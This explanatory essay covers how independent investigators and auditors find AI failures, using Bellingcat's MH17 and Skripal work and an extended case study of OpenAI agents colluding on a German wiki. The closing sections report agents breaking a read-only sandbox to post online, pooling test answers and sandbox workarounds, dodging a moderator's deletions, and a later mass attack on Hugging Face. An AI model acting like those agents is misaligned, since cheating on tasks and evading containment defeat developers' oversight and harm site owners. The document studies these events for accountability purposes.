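# How small independent investigators find AI failures that developers miss

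## Who are the independent investigators, and what does it mean for a developer to miss a failure?

An independent investigator is a person or small group that examines an AI system without working for or taking instructions from its developer. The developer, the company or other body that builds the system, can see inside it. Its staff can read the logs, rerun a failed task, test a model before release and ask the engineer who trained it. Independent investigators can usually do none of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside testing of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access.

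Even so, outsiders have found failures that developers had not detected, had not understood or had not made public. Developers have more money and more staff, and can see far more of their systems, so under what conditions do outsiders find failures that developers miss?

### Who does the work

The older branch of this work, open-source investigation, developed around wars and crimes. It establishes facts from material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, photographs, satellite images, archives or the edit history of a web page. (It is unrelated to open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change.) The best-known group is Bellingcat, a collective of researchers and journalists that began in 2014 and publishes walkthroughs of its methods. Its offshoot, the Bellingcat Volunteer Community, includes freelance journalists, people with technical skills and enthusiasts.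 Small newsrooms and human rights organisations use the same techniques.

Independent investigators don't need a license, and some do poor work. A writer for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) complained that, after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, there was a surge in X accounts that had a verification badge and the open-source label but produced poor analysis. The reliability of a finding therefore depends on the method behind it, regardless of who made it.

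The people who investigate AI systems from outside are a similar mixture. Some work in non-profit laboratories such as METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. Some form small collectives. Fortune (2026) interviewed a member of one, the Nightingale Collective, whose researchers helped to discover that AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been using a German wiki as a message board. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser.)

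Others work alone or meet on chat servers. The article *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher. Within hours of the wiki report, he was sharing more sites, which he found by giving the report's data to his own AI agent and having it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a Discord group whose members had by then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts. Many still lack independent confirmation, and in most cases the volunteers could not tell which company was running the agents.

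Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort AI evaluators by their distance from the developer. Internal testers are the developer's employees. Contractors are outsiders whom the developer selects and who work under an agreement. Brundage and colleagues found that when the agreement gives contractors access to non-public information, the developer can have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of their work. Independent investigators have no contract, so they choose their own questions and publish without asking permission, but they usually have less access.

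The boundaries are unclear, as Longpre and Appel concede. In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood Research later assessed the incident. Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for this work. Both organizations were free to reach their own conclusions, but their evidence came from OpenAI, which gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out that the earlier material was incomplete (METR, 2026).

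A regulator acts for the state, and the law can give it power to demand documents or impose penalties, which no volunteer has. Governments also run testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers take part voluntarily, so the institutes need their consent. Brundage and colleagues also argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the industry, and that private auditors under public oversight should do most of the work. They may well be right, though the view also suits several of them, whose organisations carry out such assessments.

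### Three ways of missing a failure

"Flaw" is the broadest term for something wrong with an AI system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as conditions or behaviours that make it possible to breach a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using the system. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has already occurred. A flaw can therefore exist in a product for years without causing an incident.

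When a system's intended use is merely understood and not written down, a developer can dispute whether a failure counts as a flaw. It can reply, for example, that its chatbot was never meant to give legal advice, so bad legal advice is no flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a partial solution in which developers would state each system's intent and scope in its model card, the document that describes the model, and a panel of outside experts would settle any remaining disputes.

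A missed failure is a flaw or incident that escaped the developer in one of three ways. The examples here are invented.

- The developer did not detect it. A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a children's medicine when parents ask in Tamil, and nobody at the company has ever asked in Tamil.
- The developer detected it but did not recognise it as serious. A monitoring system flags an agent's uploads to a stranger's website, and the engineer on duty files the alert under routine network noise.
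- The developer knew and did not disclose it. A company learns that its assistant has been revealing customers' home addresses, repairs the fault and tells no one.

Spending money on better testing is a good way to reduce undetected failures, because it pays for more testers, languages and hours. It helps less with unrecognised failures, because the developer already has the evidence but lacks someone who understands it or has the standing to raise an alarm. It does very little about undisclosed failures, which testing has already found. A developer that tests more thoroughly but publishes no more than before will accumulate more failures that the public does not know about.

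Brundage and colleagues trace the weakness of in-house evaluation to two causes. Developers cannot fully anticipate or understand the risks of what they build, and they have a conflict of interest, since the company that wants to ship the product also decides whether it is safe to ship. Extra testing addresses the first problem, but the second needs a different remedy, such as a legal duty to report. Longpre and colleagues note in *FLARE-AI* that Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act is an early example of rules that require incident reports. Outside investigators are another remedy, because an outsider who already has the evidence can disclose it even if the developer stays silent.

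The three kinds look much the same from outside. The investigator sees the failure and sees that the company has published nothing about it, which could be due to either ignorance or concealment. To show that a developer knew, an investigator needs evidence about the developer as well as the system, such as an internal message, a court filing or a visitor log. The researchers who found the German wiki relied on visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI when they concluded that the company had noticed. A single failure can also change kind over time, from undetected to misjudged to known and unreported.

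Developers sometimes have good reason to keep quiet about a flaw. Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one AI system often exists in similar systems, so publishing it before anyone has repaired it can put more people at risk. A developer that says nothing for two weeks while it fixes a flaw, and then explains, is following ordinary security practice. Silence is harder to judge when the fix was finished long ago, or when the people affected could have protected themselves had they known.

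### How an open-source investigation proceeds

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is the fullest public account of the method. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, wrote the manual with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate war crimes and human rights violations, often in places they cannot enter. An outsider investigating a closed company is in a comparable position.

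Suppose a short video posted online shows a driverless car entering a street that police have closed, and the operator says it has no record of the event.

The investigator first asks whether one of this operator's cars entered this street while it was closed, a question narrow enough to answer. OHCHR advises recording known facts, assumptions and missing information separately, because people tend to start treating unlabelled assumptions as facts.

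Investigators then search with keywords in every relevant language and script, and record how they found each useful item. They may use only material that any member of the public may view, buy or formally request from a government office. They may not break into an account or message the person who filmed the video. A reporter would send that message, but OHCHR counts doing so as a different kind of inquiry.

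Investigators need to save copies as they work, because platforms remove posts and users delete their own. For material that may reach a court, OHCHR's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page. It also recommends computing a hash, a string of characters derived from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. The investigator leaves the original copy untouched and works on a duplicate.

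Verification takes up most of the labour. The investigator works out where a video was filmed by matching shopfronts, road markings or a church tower against maps and satellite images. Shadow lengths and the weather help establish when it was filmed. To identify the author, the investigator looks for the earliest copy and checks whether the account's other posts seem to come from someone who lives in that city. OHCHR prefers to speak of the first copy *found* online, since the original may have been removed. Even the earliest online version may not reveal the source, because people may have shared the video by email or in private messaging groups before anyone posted it publicly. Authorship is even harder to establish for AI agents, because an account that calls itself an OpenAI agent might belong to a person having fun. The Swarmchasers have yet to rule this out for many of their finds.

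A second trace should support the first and be independent of it. In the invented case, this could be footage from a shop's webcam or a photograph by another passer-by. Five news sites that embed the same video add no independent evidence. OHCHR lists such circular reporting among the persistent risks of online investigation.

Last, the investigator publishes the evidence along with the conclusion. A guide on GIJN's site tells beginners to include every step, so that a reader can reach the same result without a leap of logic. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* released its data about the German wiki online, with personal details removed, and invited others to write their own analyses. Wiedermann-Möller's search for more sites started from that data.

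In practice, investigators return to searching when verification turns up a detail that raises a new question. OHCHR acknowledges that its standards, designed with courts in mind, may be stricter than those usual in journalism and campaigning. A volunteer's finding can be sound without a hash value, but it will be harder to defend if the page disappears and the company disputes that the page ever existed.

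### How an audit of an AI product differs

Open-source investigators look for traces that an event has left behind, while auditors produce their own evidence. An audit, unlike a chance discovery, is a planned examination of a system against a stated question or standard. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI audits more narrowly, as requiring deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. Under the wider definition, a researcher with an ordinary account and a good plan can also carry out an audit.

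In another invented example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice on tenancy law in Turkish than in German. The auditor fixes the set of prompts, say fifty questions that tenants really ask, before seeing any answers. Otherwise the auditor would be tempted to keep only the prompts that embarrass the company.

The auditor then puts each prompt to the system many times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a dangerous answer appears with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that occurs once in a hundred answers, twenty tries give only an 18 per cent chance of catching it, while three hundred give 95 per cent. A single alarming screenshot shows that an answer is possible but not whether it is common, so Longpre and Appel recommend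 that a report on a faulty output state how often it appears for the relevant prompts.

Next the auditor codes the answers, which means sorting them into categories such as correct, incomplete and harmful by rules written in advance. Ideally two people who know the subject do this separately and check how often they agree. If two tenancy lawyers cannot agree on what counts as harmful, the percentage of answers coded as harmful means little.

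Finally, the auditor compares results. If 12 per cent of the Turkish answers are wrong, the questions may simply be difficult, but if only 3 per cent are wrong for the same questions in German, the difference suggests that the language is the problem. With good enough notes, the auditor can also compare rival products, or the same product a month later. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the channel through which the user reached it. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, come in several versions and modes, and people use them through a website, through a direct connection for programmers and inside other companies' products. A fault in one of these may not exist in the others.

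The two methods also go wrong in different ways. A trace can be forged or misattributed, but once the investigator has verified and preserved it, it remains accurate. An audit result can go out of date because developers keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit also misses whatever its question leaves out. For example, fifty prompts about tenancy law won't reveal agents leaving messages for one another on a wiki. But once somebody has come across a strange case, an audit can establish whether it was a one-off or happens regularly.

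## How good is the record of open-source investigation groups?

Most open-source findings can never be checked against an official one. Those on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) are an exception. A missile shot down the airliner over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Bellingcat, whose website Eliot Higgins had started three days before the crash, published its account of the missile launcher that November. Five countries spent years on a criminal investigation of the same events, and a Dutch court ruled in 2022.

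### Placing and dating the launcher

After the crash, people shared photographs and videos of a Buk, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile launcher on tracks, in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. For Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014), a team of six mapped six sightings. The first five followed a route east from Donetsk through Zuhres and Torez to Snizhne, where the launcher appeared in both a photograph and a video. The last was a video from Luhansk, about 75 kilometres to the north.

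Locations were easier to establish than times, because buildings and road junctions don't move. The magazine Paris Match said the Donetsk photograph it published was taken at about 11 a.m., and the team judged the shadows consistent with that. A closer shadow analysis in Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015) put the time between 10:00 and 10:15. The original check had been too imprecise to catch a 45-minute error.

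A satellite image later fitted the revised time better. According to Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat group publishes satellite images confirming presence of Buk in eastern Ukraine*, Google Earth released a picture in June 2016 that showed the Buk and its truck at 11:08 in Makiivka, just east of Donetsk. Bellingcat had already bought parts of this image to search the main road for the convoy, but the convoy had taken a detour, so the Buk was in a part Bellingcat hadn't bought.

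Residents' posts on Twitter and on VKontakte, a Russian social network, supported the route, but the time of a post shows only the latest moment at which its author could have seen or heard of the convoy. Three people reported the convoy in Torez between 12:07 and 12:26, while a tweet about Shakhtarsk, which the convoy must have passed earlier, came at 12:41. The posts are valuable because several people wrote them hours before the crash, which happened at about 4:20 p.m., and so before anyone had a reason to invent evidence about it.

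A photograph from Snizhne shows the Buk off its truck and driving south under its own power. The shadows indicate that it was taken at about 1:30 p.m. Associated Press reporters independently saw a launcher with four missiles in the town at roughly that time, which supports the sighting.

The Luhansk video was more contested. Ukraine's interior ministry, which was not a neutral source, released it on 18 July. It shows a launcher with at least one missile missing. Russia's Ministry of Defence replied that the video was filmed in Krasnoarmeysk, a town under Ukrainian control, and cited a street address on a roadside billboard. Bellingcat traced the location to separatist-held Luhansk and published a resident's photograph of the same billboard, whose text did not match the ministry's version. Bellingcat acknowledged that it could not establish exactly when the video was filmed.

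### Tracing the launcher to a Russian brigade

The route indicated who held the launcher on 17 July but not who had supplied it. To find the supplier, the team searched YouTube, Instagram and Russian social networks and collected 16 videos of a military convoy travelling from Kursk in Russia towards the Ukrainian border between 23 and 25 June. Eight of them show a Buk that the team called 3×2 because the middle digit of its number had worn away.

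Soldiers' online posts linked the convoy to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based near Kursk. On 25 June, one member of the brigade had posted a photograph showing a numbered Buk and a transporter's licence plate that match vehicles in the videos. Others had posted certificates from an exercise that ran from 22 June to 25 July. According to a local news report, soldiers in the convoy had told residents they were going to strengthen border control.

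Finding these posts, unlike measuring shadows, required Russian search terms and place names, and some familiarity with local pages such as "Overheard in Torez" on VKontakte, where the team suspected that the Torez photograph had first appeared.

The team still had to show that the Buk in the Russian convoy was the one in Donetsk. Its number was not enough because, as Bellingcat's *The lost digit BUK 3x2* (2016) later explained, several brigades could each have a Buk with the same number. So the team compared the position of painted markings, including a stray white splash, and the dents in the side skirt, the strip that runs above the tracks. They digitally flattened the angled Donetsk photograph and laid it over stills from the convoy. No other Buk they tried matched nearly as well.

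One stretch of the skirt did not match. The team reasoned that metal bent outwards would cause this mismatch in a photograph taken at an angle, and then found the bent metal in two of the Russian videos. This was a fair test, since the videos might have shown a straight edge. But the team could compare only Buks it had pictures of, and it did not estimate how often two different launchers would look this similar.

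Volunteers did most of the work, without a grant or a client. Higgins told Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, that Bellingcat at the time was more or less himself and about £50,000 he had raised from the public. The investigators coordinated over Slack, an office chat service. They also relied on professional journalists. Paris Match called the truck's owner, who said that separatists had stolen it and that there was no other like it in the region.

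### What the official investigation added

On 24 May 2018 the Joint Investigation Team (JIT), made up of investigators and prosecutors from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine, announced that the launcher came from the 53rd Brigade. Bellingcat had reached the same conclusion three and a half years earlier. In the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Speakers text JIT MH17 press meeting* (2018), Wilbert Paulissen, a senior Dutch police officer, acknowledged Bellingcat's earlier finding and explained that the JIT needed evidence that would stand up in court, which took a lot of time to collect and validate.

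This agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because the JIT applied Bellingcat's method to similar and probably overlapping material. Like Bellingcat, it built what it called a fingerprint of the launcher, and it matched images from 23 to 25 June with footage from 17 and 18 July. But the JIT worked carefully, compared many more launchers, and also had witness statements that pointed to the brigade. The German newsroom Correctiv had separately rechecked the locations of the photographs and followed the Buk's route.

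Volunteers could not have gathered other parts of the official evidence. Forensic experts examined missile parts from the wreckage and from victims' bodies, and the JIT detonated a missile to compare the fragments. It also had telephone data from Ukraine. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022), the judges had no doubt that a Buk missile fired from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, had hit the aircraft. They sentenced three men to life imprisonment and acquitted a fourth. In Eurozine's *We aren’t telling you what we think*, Higgins described trial evidence that had not come from open sources.

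Bellingcat had also tried to narrow down who was involved. For *MH17* (2016), its researchers studied the brigade's soldiers through their online traces. They published the results with false names and blurred faces, and gave the JIT an uncensored copy. Two years later, the JIT was still asking the public who had been in the crew and what orders they had received. Russia continued to contest the findings. After its Ministry of Defence held another press conference in September 2018, the Dutch Public Prosecution Service restated them in *Reaction JIT to press conference of Russian Ministry of Defense* (2018).

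### The disputed satellite images

Bellingcat's best-known methodological failure came from the same inquiry. Four days after the crash, the Russian ministry had published satellite images as proof that Ukraine had moved Buks into position. One image, dated 17 July, shows a launcher missing from a Ukrainian base, and another shows two launchers in a field. Bellingcat wrote in *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) that its work "clearly and undoubtedly" showed that the images had been falsely dated and altered with Photoshop.

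Part of the argument rested on error level analysis. Saving a JPEG loses detail. The analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each part changes. A region pasted in from elsewhere may stand out because it has a different compression history. The team found a difference around a cloud on the right of the base image, compared the cloud with a single similar one from Google Earth, and concluded that somebody had very probably added it.

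Jens Kriese, a German expert in image forensics, called the method invalid. Error level analysis measures compression, and a person has to infer tampering from the result. But compression can vary across a picture for innocent reasons, and the ministry had openly added labels and boxes. The Photoshop data in the file were weak evidence too, since people also use Photoshop to crop and label pictures. Even the *Tutorial* for FotoForensics, the tool that Bellingcat used, warns that an analysis may answer a different question from the one the user has in mind.

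The report also contained a better argument. According to the broadcaster DW, the team compared vegetation in the photograph with dated pictures on Google Earth and concluded that it was taken between 1 and 18 June. Bellingcat's reply to its critics, *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015), built on this approach and used no error level analysis. Readers paid for a commercial satellite image of the base, taken at 11:08 a.m. on 17 July, within 36 minutes of the time on the Russian picture. In it, the Buk that the ministry said had left was still there, other vehicles stood in different places, and a patch of vegetation had gone. Worn grass in the Russian images matched a picture from 30 May, and plough marks were missing from a third Russian image.

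This comparison is strong evidence that the dates were wrong. Bellingcat went further and ruled out an honest mistake, because the ministry had insisted that the images were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time". But officials can insist on a date without having checked it, so deliberate deception is a reasonable inference but not proven. The purchased image covered only the base, so Bellingcat could not use it to check the picture of two Buks in a field.

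Others took that up in 2016. The satellite tracker Marco Langbroek, on his blog SatTrackCam (2016), calculated where the Russian satellite had passed. He found that it could have photographed the field only at a slant, which did not seem to fit the angle of the launchers in the picture. Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), at a research centre in Monterey, California, analysed both images with professional forensic software. They judged the images so heavily altered that they were worthless as evidence, but allowed that somebody might only have sharpened the launchers.

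Their result supports Bellingcat only in part, though it has been read as a vindication. Dill and colleagues considered the cloud on the left almost certainly altered or added, and the one on the right more than likely altered. Bellingcat had dismissed the left cloud as innocuous and built its case on the right one. The professional software did not end the dispute either. *'Fraud' Alleged in NYT's MH-17 Report* (Parry, 2016) quoted Neal Krawetz, the founder of FotoForensics, calling the new report "outright fraud". The dating based on fields and vehicles has held up better than any of the pixel analyses.

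### The Skripal identifications

Bellingcat used a different kind of evidence in its next famous case, the March 2018 poisoning in Salisbury of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. British officials released camera footage of two suspects, who told the Russian broadcaster RT that they had come as tourists. Bellingcat and The Insider, a Russian news site, then identified them as Anatoliy Chepiga and Alexander Mishkin of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 2019 Bellingcat named a third officer, Denis Sergeyev, and traced his movements in London from phone data. British police confirmed the three names in 2021.

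The investigators obtained passport, travel and vehicle records from Russian databases, some leaked and some bought from people with access, so this was not open-source investigation in the strict sense. OHCHR's later standards would rule out a passport file bought from a corrupt official. Readers can look up the Luhansk billboard themselves, but they have to trust Bellingcat that a passport file is genuine and that nobody planted it. The Russian foreign ministry made the same point when it objected that the database was not public.

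This work required more specialised knowledge of Russian and Russian records than the search for the convoy did. One suspect's passport file was stamped with an instruction to clerks not to give out information. An investigator had to read the stamp and know that ordinary citizens' files don't have one.

### Two other small groups

The Russian activist Ruslan Leviev founded the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT) in 2014, and it had five members in 2022. It tracks the Russian armed forces through soldiers' posts, obituaries and videos of military transport. In September 2015, weeks before Moscow announced its air campaign in Syria, the team published posts by Russian servicemen that placed them in the country. Native speakers can easily read this material, including its slang and unit nicknames. They can also tell a boast from a routine message home, which is harder with a dictionary or a translation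 program.

Oryx, a Dutch website, relies less on language skills and more on knowledge of military equipment. Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans, who had both worked for Bellingcat and written about the North Korean army, became known for listing the vehicles that Russia and Ukraine lost after the 2022 invasion. They counted a loss only if a photograph or video showed it. Knowing Russian and Ukrainian helps with finding the images, but it mostly takes a trained eye to tell one burnt-out tank from another and to notice when two pictures show the same wreck. Because many losses never appear in a picture, the lists are minimum counts.

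### Do these groups serve Western governments?

Within months of the first MH17 report, the pro-Kremlin outlet Sputnik suggested that Higgins had ties to the CIA (The Moscow Times, 2015). Mint Press, an American website, made a similar accusation, calling Bellingcat a "war propaganda firm" in league with Western intelligence agencies (Salon, 2018).

It has some basis. Bellingcat has taken grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, and its work is useful to Western officials. Daniel Fried, a retired American diplomat, said that this work spares a government the internal argument over revealing its own sources. The CIA's journal published a favorable review of Higgins's book, *We are Bellingcat* (2021).

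Higgins replies that most of the grant money pays for things such as training and translation, and that anyone can check the published evidence. Bellingcat has also reported findings that embarrassed Western governments, including remains of an American-type bomb at a mosque near Aleppo in 2017 and an American-made one after a Saudi-led strike in Yemen in 2018. The Russian state has a strong motive to find flaws in Bellingcat's work, but its attempts have often been weak. Aric Toler, who co-wrote the 2014 report, told the Washington Examiner (*A Thorn in the Kremlin's Side*) that when he asked Russian officials for clarification, they sent about 20 pages, ten of them copied from a blog post.

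The fact that a government finds a group's work useful is poor evidence that it controls the group. The source of the funding matters little for the MH17 investigation, because even a hostile reader can retrace the steps. It matters more for the Skripal investigation, where readers can't do that. Checking a group's reports also doesn't settle whether funding and sympathy affect which cases it takes up. If they do, the group could give a lopsided picture of who commits crimes even if every report is accurate.

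### Did they discover anything that governments did not know?

Intelligence agencies had some of the MH17 facts early. Two days after the crash, in *Not an air attack* (Winogradow and Bushuev, 2014), a Russian military journalist cited American news reports that US intelligence had registered the launcher's position and the launch. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service told a parliamentary committee, whose report appeared in 2017, that Russia had beyond reasonable doubt supplied the launcher and taken it back. The JIT complained that some of the information it needed was secret, mostly because it came from foreign militaries. The volunteers therefore largely made public what some officials already knew.

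The president of Germany's foreign intelligence agency, the BND, told a closed parliamentary committee in October 2014 that separatists had shot the aircraft down, according to The Moscow Times' *German Report Blames Pro-Russian Separatists for MH17 Crash in Ukraine* (2014). Consortium News, a site sceptical of the Western account, cited the same Der Spiegel report and noted that the agency also believed the separatists had captured the Buk from a Ukrainian base. The agency published no evidence. If Der Spiegel's report was accurate, the BND had satellite images but was wrong about the launcher's origin, which six people on a chat service correctly identified a month later. A senior British security official later told The Spectator Australia that Bellingcat was "way ahead of us on many things", but the official was anonymous, so the remark is weak evidence.

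### Why the famous cases do not give a success rate

The MH17 and Skripal investigations are famous partly because their findings held up. A group that identifies the wrong vehicle in an obscure skirmish may never learn of its error, since no court or police force will look into it. Working out an error rate would require a list of all findings, including minor and withdrawn ones, because ten well-known successes could come from twelve investigations or from a thousand.

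Most academic work on Bellingcat does not measure how often its findings are right. Ilyuk (2019), in *Journalistic Investigations in the Digital Age of Post-Truth Politics*, analysed how Bellingcat's journalists reconstructed the MH17 case. Esmond (2021), a British police detective for 31 years, compared the group's unregulated practice with that of police and intelligence agencies, which have come under growing oversight. Oversight might reduce errors, but comparing rules does not show how many errors Bellingcat makes.

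A study of accuracy would have to score individual claims, because one report can contain both good and bad ones. The 2014 report called the evidence that separatists held a Buk "undeniable", but described a resemblance in camouflage netting as not conclusive in any way. The May 2015 report claimed certainty both about dates that later evidence supported and about digital alterations that its method could not establish. Scoring that report by its main conclusion would hide the error. Oryx's lists would be easier to start with, since anyone could draw a few hundred entries at random and check them against the photographs.

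## How did outsiders find OpenAI's agents on a German wiki?

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers, about 25 years old and almost dormant. In the ten years before May 2026, people edited it about 20 times. That spring and early summer, AI agents from OpenAI left thousands of messages for one another there. Four researchers published the discovery on 4 September 2026. OpenAI confirmed it the next day but had not publicly disclosed it before then.

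The four were Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. Von Arx heads the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and Kitts worked for it as a contractor. Slade Byrd used to be a quantitative trader. Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. They published their findings on collusion.wiki, where they acknowledged that they could see only what the agents had written in public. OpenAI held the agents' internal reasoning, which would show much more about what the agents were trying to do.

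### The search

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the researchers wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the open web. They found the wiki in late August, according to the Reuters article that broke the story, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

The researchers had tried several methods. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes their appendix on the one that led to DseWiki. It started from a guess about how a restricted agent would behave. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a version of the question of where an agent could still leave a message if its developer let it read web pages but not post anything. Kimi's answers included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and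 the researchers used a script to explore each category. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program Kimi listed was one that DseWiki appears to use in some version.

The researchers had, in effect, used one AI model to guess where others would go. This may also explain why so many agents ended up on the same forgotten site. When collusion.wiki's report appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that each agent had searched for a suitable site independently and that DseWiki came early on the list. Willison thought that training might have rewarded agents for using the wiki, so that later agents went there without having to search. OpenAI could settle the question from its records, but it had not publicly explained why its agents chose the sites they did when Reuters returned to the story on 9 September.

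### What the agents were doing there

The agents were working on timed research tasks, most of which had five questions, many about obscure public statistics. One wiki page, judging by its name, was about American cashiers with master's degrees. In that task, the agents believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds to answer the first question. During the break of about 43 minutes that followed, they could search the web and prepare, but they didn't know what the next question was, so another agent's answers were very useful.

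OpenAI apparently intended the agents to read the web but not write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway, and they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around the limits of their sandbox, the restricted computing environment they ran in. The researchers call this collusion, meaning that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage their developer had not intended. The researchers could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

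Moderators deleted many of the pages, but the researchers could rebuild most of them because DseWiki keeps a record of every edit longer than 64 characters. They published the result on their own site, leaving out ordinary users' contributions but including the moderators' deletions. A few pages are permanently lost because the agents used several sites with different rules about what to keep.

Published counts of the agents' posts and edits vary. The researchers report about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) put the number on DseWiki at roughly 17,000.

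### From 11 May to 2 July

Willison supplied the date of the moderator's first clean-up and the number of edits in the busiest week. The other dates come from the researchers' timeline.

- **11 May:** In the earliest trace, agents try to edit a public test wiki.
- **24 May:** Agents write to DseWiki for the first time, posting lists of links that are useful for their tasks.
- **2 June:** A human moderator notices the posts and cleans them up.
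- **16 June:** Activity jumps. Agents start to address one another directly and make about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **19 June:** An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order. It makes a backup page whose name starts with ZZZ, so that it will last longer.
- **21 June:** Internet addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time.
- **22 June:** The agents abruptly stop, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days.
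- **26 June:** Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki. This one day accounts for 30 per cent of all the activity that the researchers ascribe to people at the company.
- **1–2 July:** Agents make a last burst of edits, on a different topic.

### Tying the posts to OpenAI

The wiki had been getting two edits a year, then got thirteen thousand in a week, or more than one a minute, day and night. That rate and the exam-like questions leave little doubt that AI agents made the edits, but they do not show whose agents they were.

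About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though anyone could have picked such a name. Server logs also showed that most of the posts came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts the share at about 98.5 per cent of nearly 17,000 edits. But Azure has many customers, so this figure is better evidence that the posts had a common origin than that they came from OpenAI.

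The visits are stronger evidence. Unlike most websites, DseWiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, and the researchers warned their readers about this before giving the link. The log showed people at OpenAI repeatedly reading a wiki that hardly anyone else used, starting the day before the posts stopped. A hoaxer could have invented the names and rented the servers, but would also have had to attract OpenAI's staff and stop posting the day after they arrived. OpenAI's confirmation on 5 September settled the matter for DseWiki, but not for most of the sites found later.

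### What OpenAI knew, and which kind of failure this was

The researchers concluded that OpenAI had found the message board around 21 June and shut the activity down. The evidence is circumstantial, and the task may have ended on its own. Edits in July also show that whatever happened on 22 June did not permanently stop every agent. Still, 33 addresses in one day is unlikely to be a coincidence.

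Two sources told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" but kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. "Weeks ago" could mean August rather than June. Some employees may have known well before senior people did.

OpenAI's own correspondence also contained a hint. On 31 August, the company answered questions from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote. Casar (2026) replied on 2 September, two days before the wiki report appeared, and complained that OpenAI would not describe or count these activities. The footnote is consistent with the agents' activity on the wiki, but it may refer to something else.

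For the four weeks before its staff came to the wiki on 21 June, OpenAI seems not to have detected agents that a volunteer moderator had already noticed. Nobody outside the company knows what brought the staff there. An internal monitor may well have done so, which means Stan's (2026) headline for the technology news site The Next Web, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, goes too far.

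OpenAI knew about the failure from late June, or August at the latest, and did not disclose it. The researchers' contribution in September was mainly to publicize it. As far as anyone can tell, they found nothing on DseWiki that OpenAI had not already seen, but without them the public might never have heard of it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI also misjudged how serious the incident was, since outside experts disagreed. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the agents' tampering with the site attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, compared the messages to an underground network. But Reuters said similar posts on other sites fell short of hacking and were in some ways closer to spam.

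The timing of the wiki activity made it more than a case of cheating on a test, though an engineer could reasonably have treated it as one. On 27 June, the day after OpenAI's busiest day on the wiki, a security alert at the company flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to evaluations and let the run continue, and less than two weeks later about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. The responders were the people who most needed to know about the wiki. Either they knew and had good reason to take the alert more seriously, or the colleagues who had been reading the wiki had not told them.

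OpenAI's report of 26 August on the Hugging Face attack did not explicitly mention the wiki. A spokesperson said that the wiki did not belong in that report because the two events were unrelated, and that the company had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and disclosing relevant incidents. The researchers also believe that different groups of agents were responsible for the two events, so leaving the wiki out of that report is defensible. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry could not have disclosed the wiki incident either, since according to Casar it covered only 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could still have published a separate notice.

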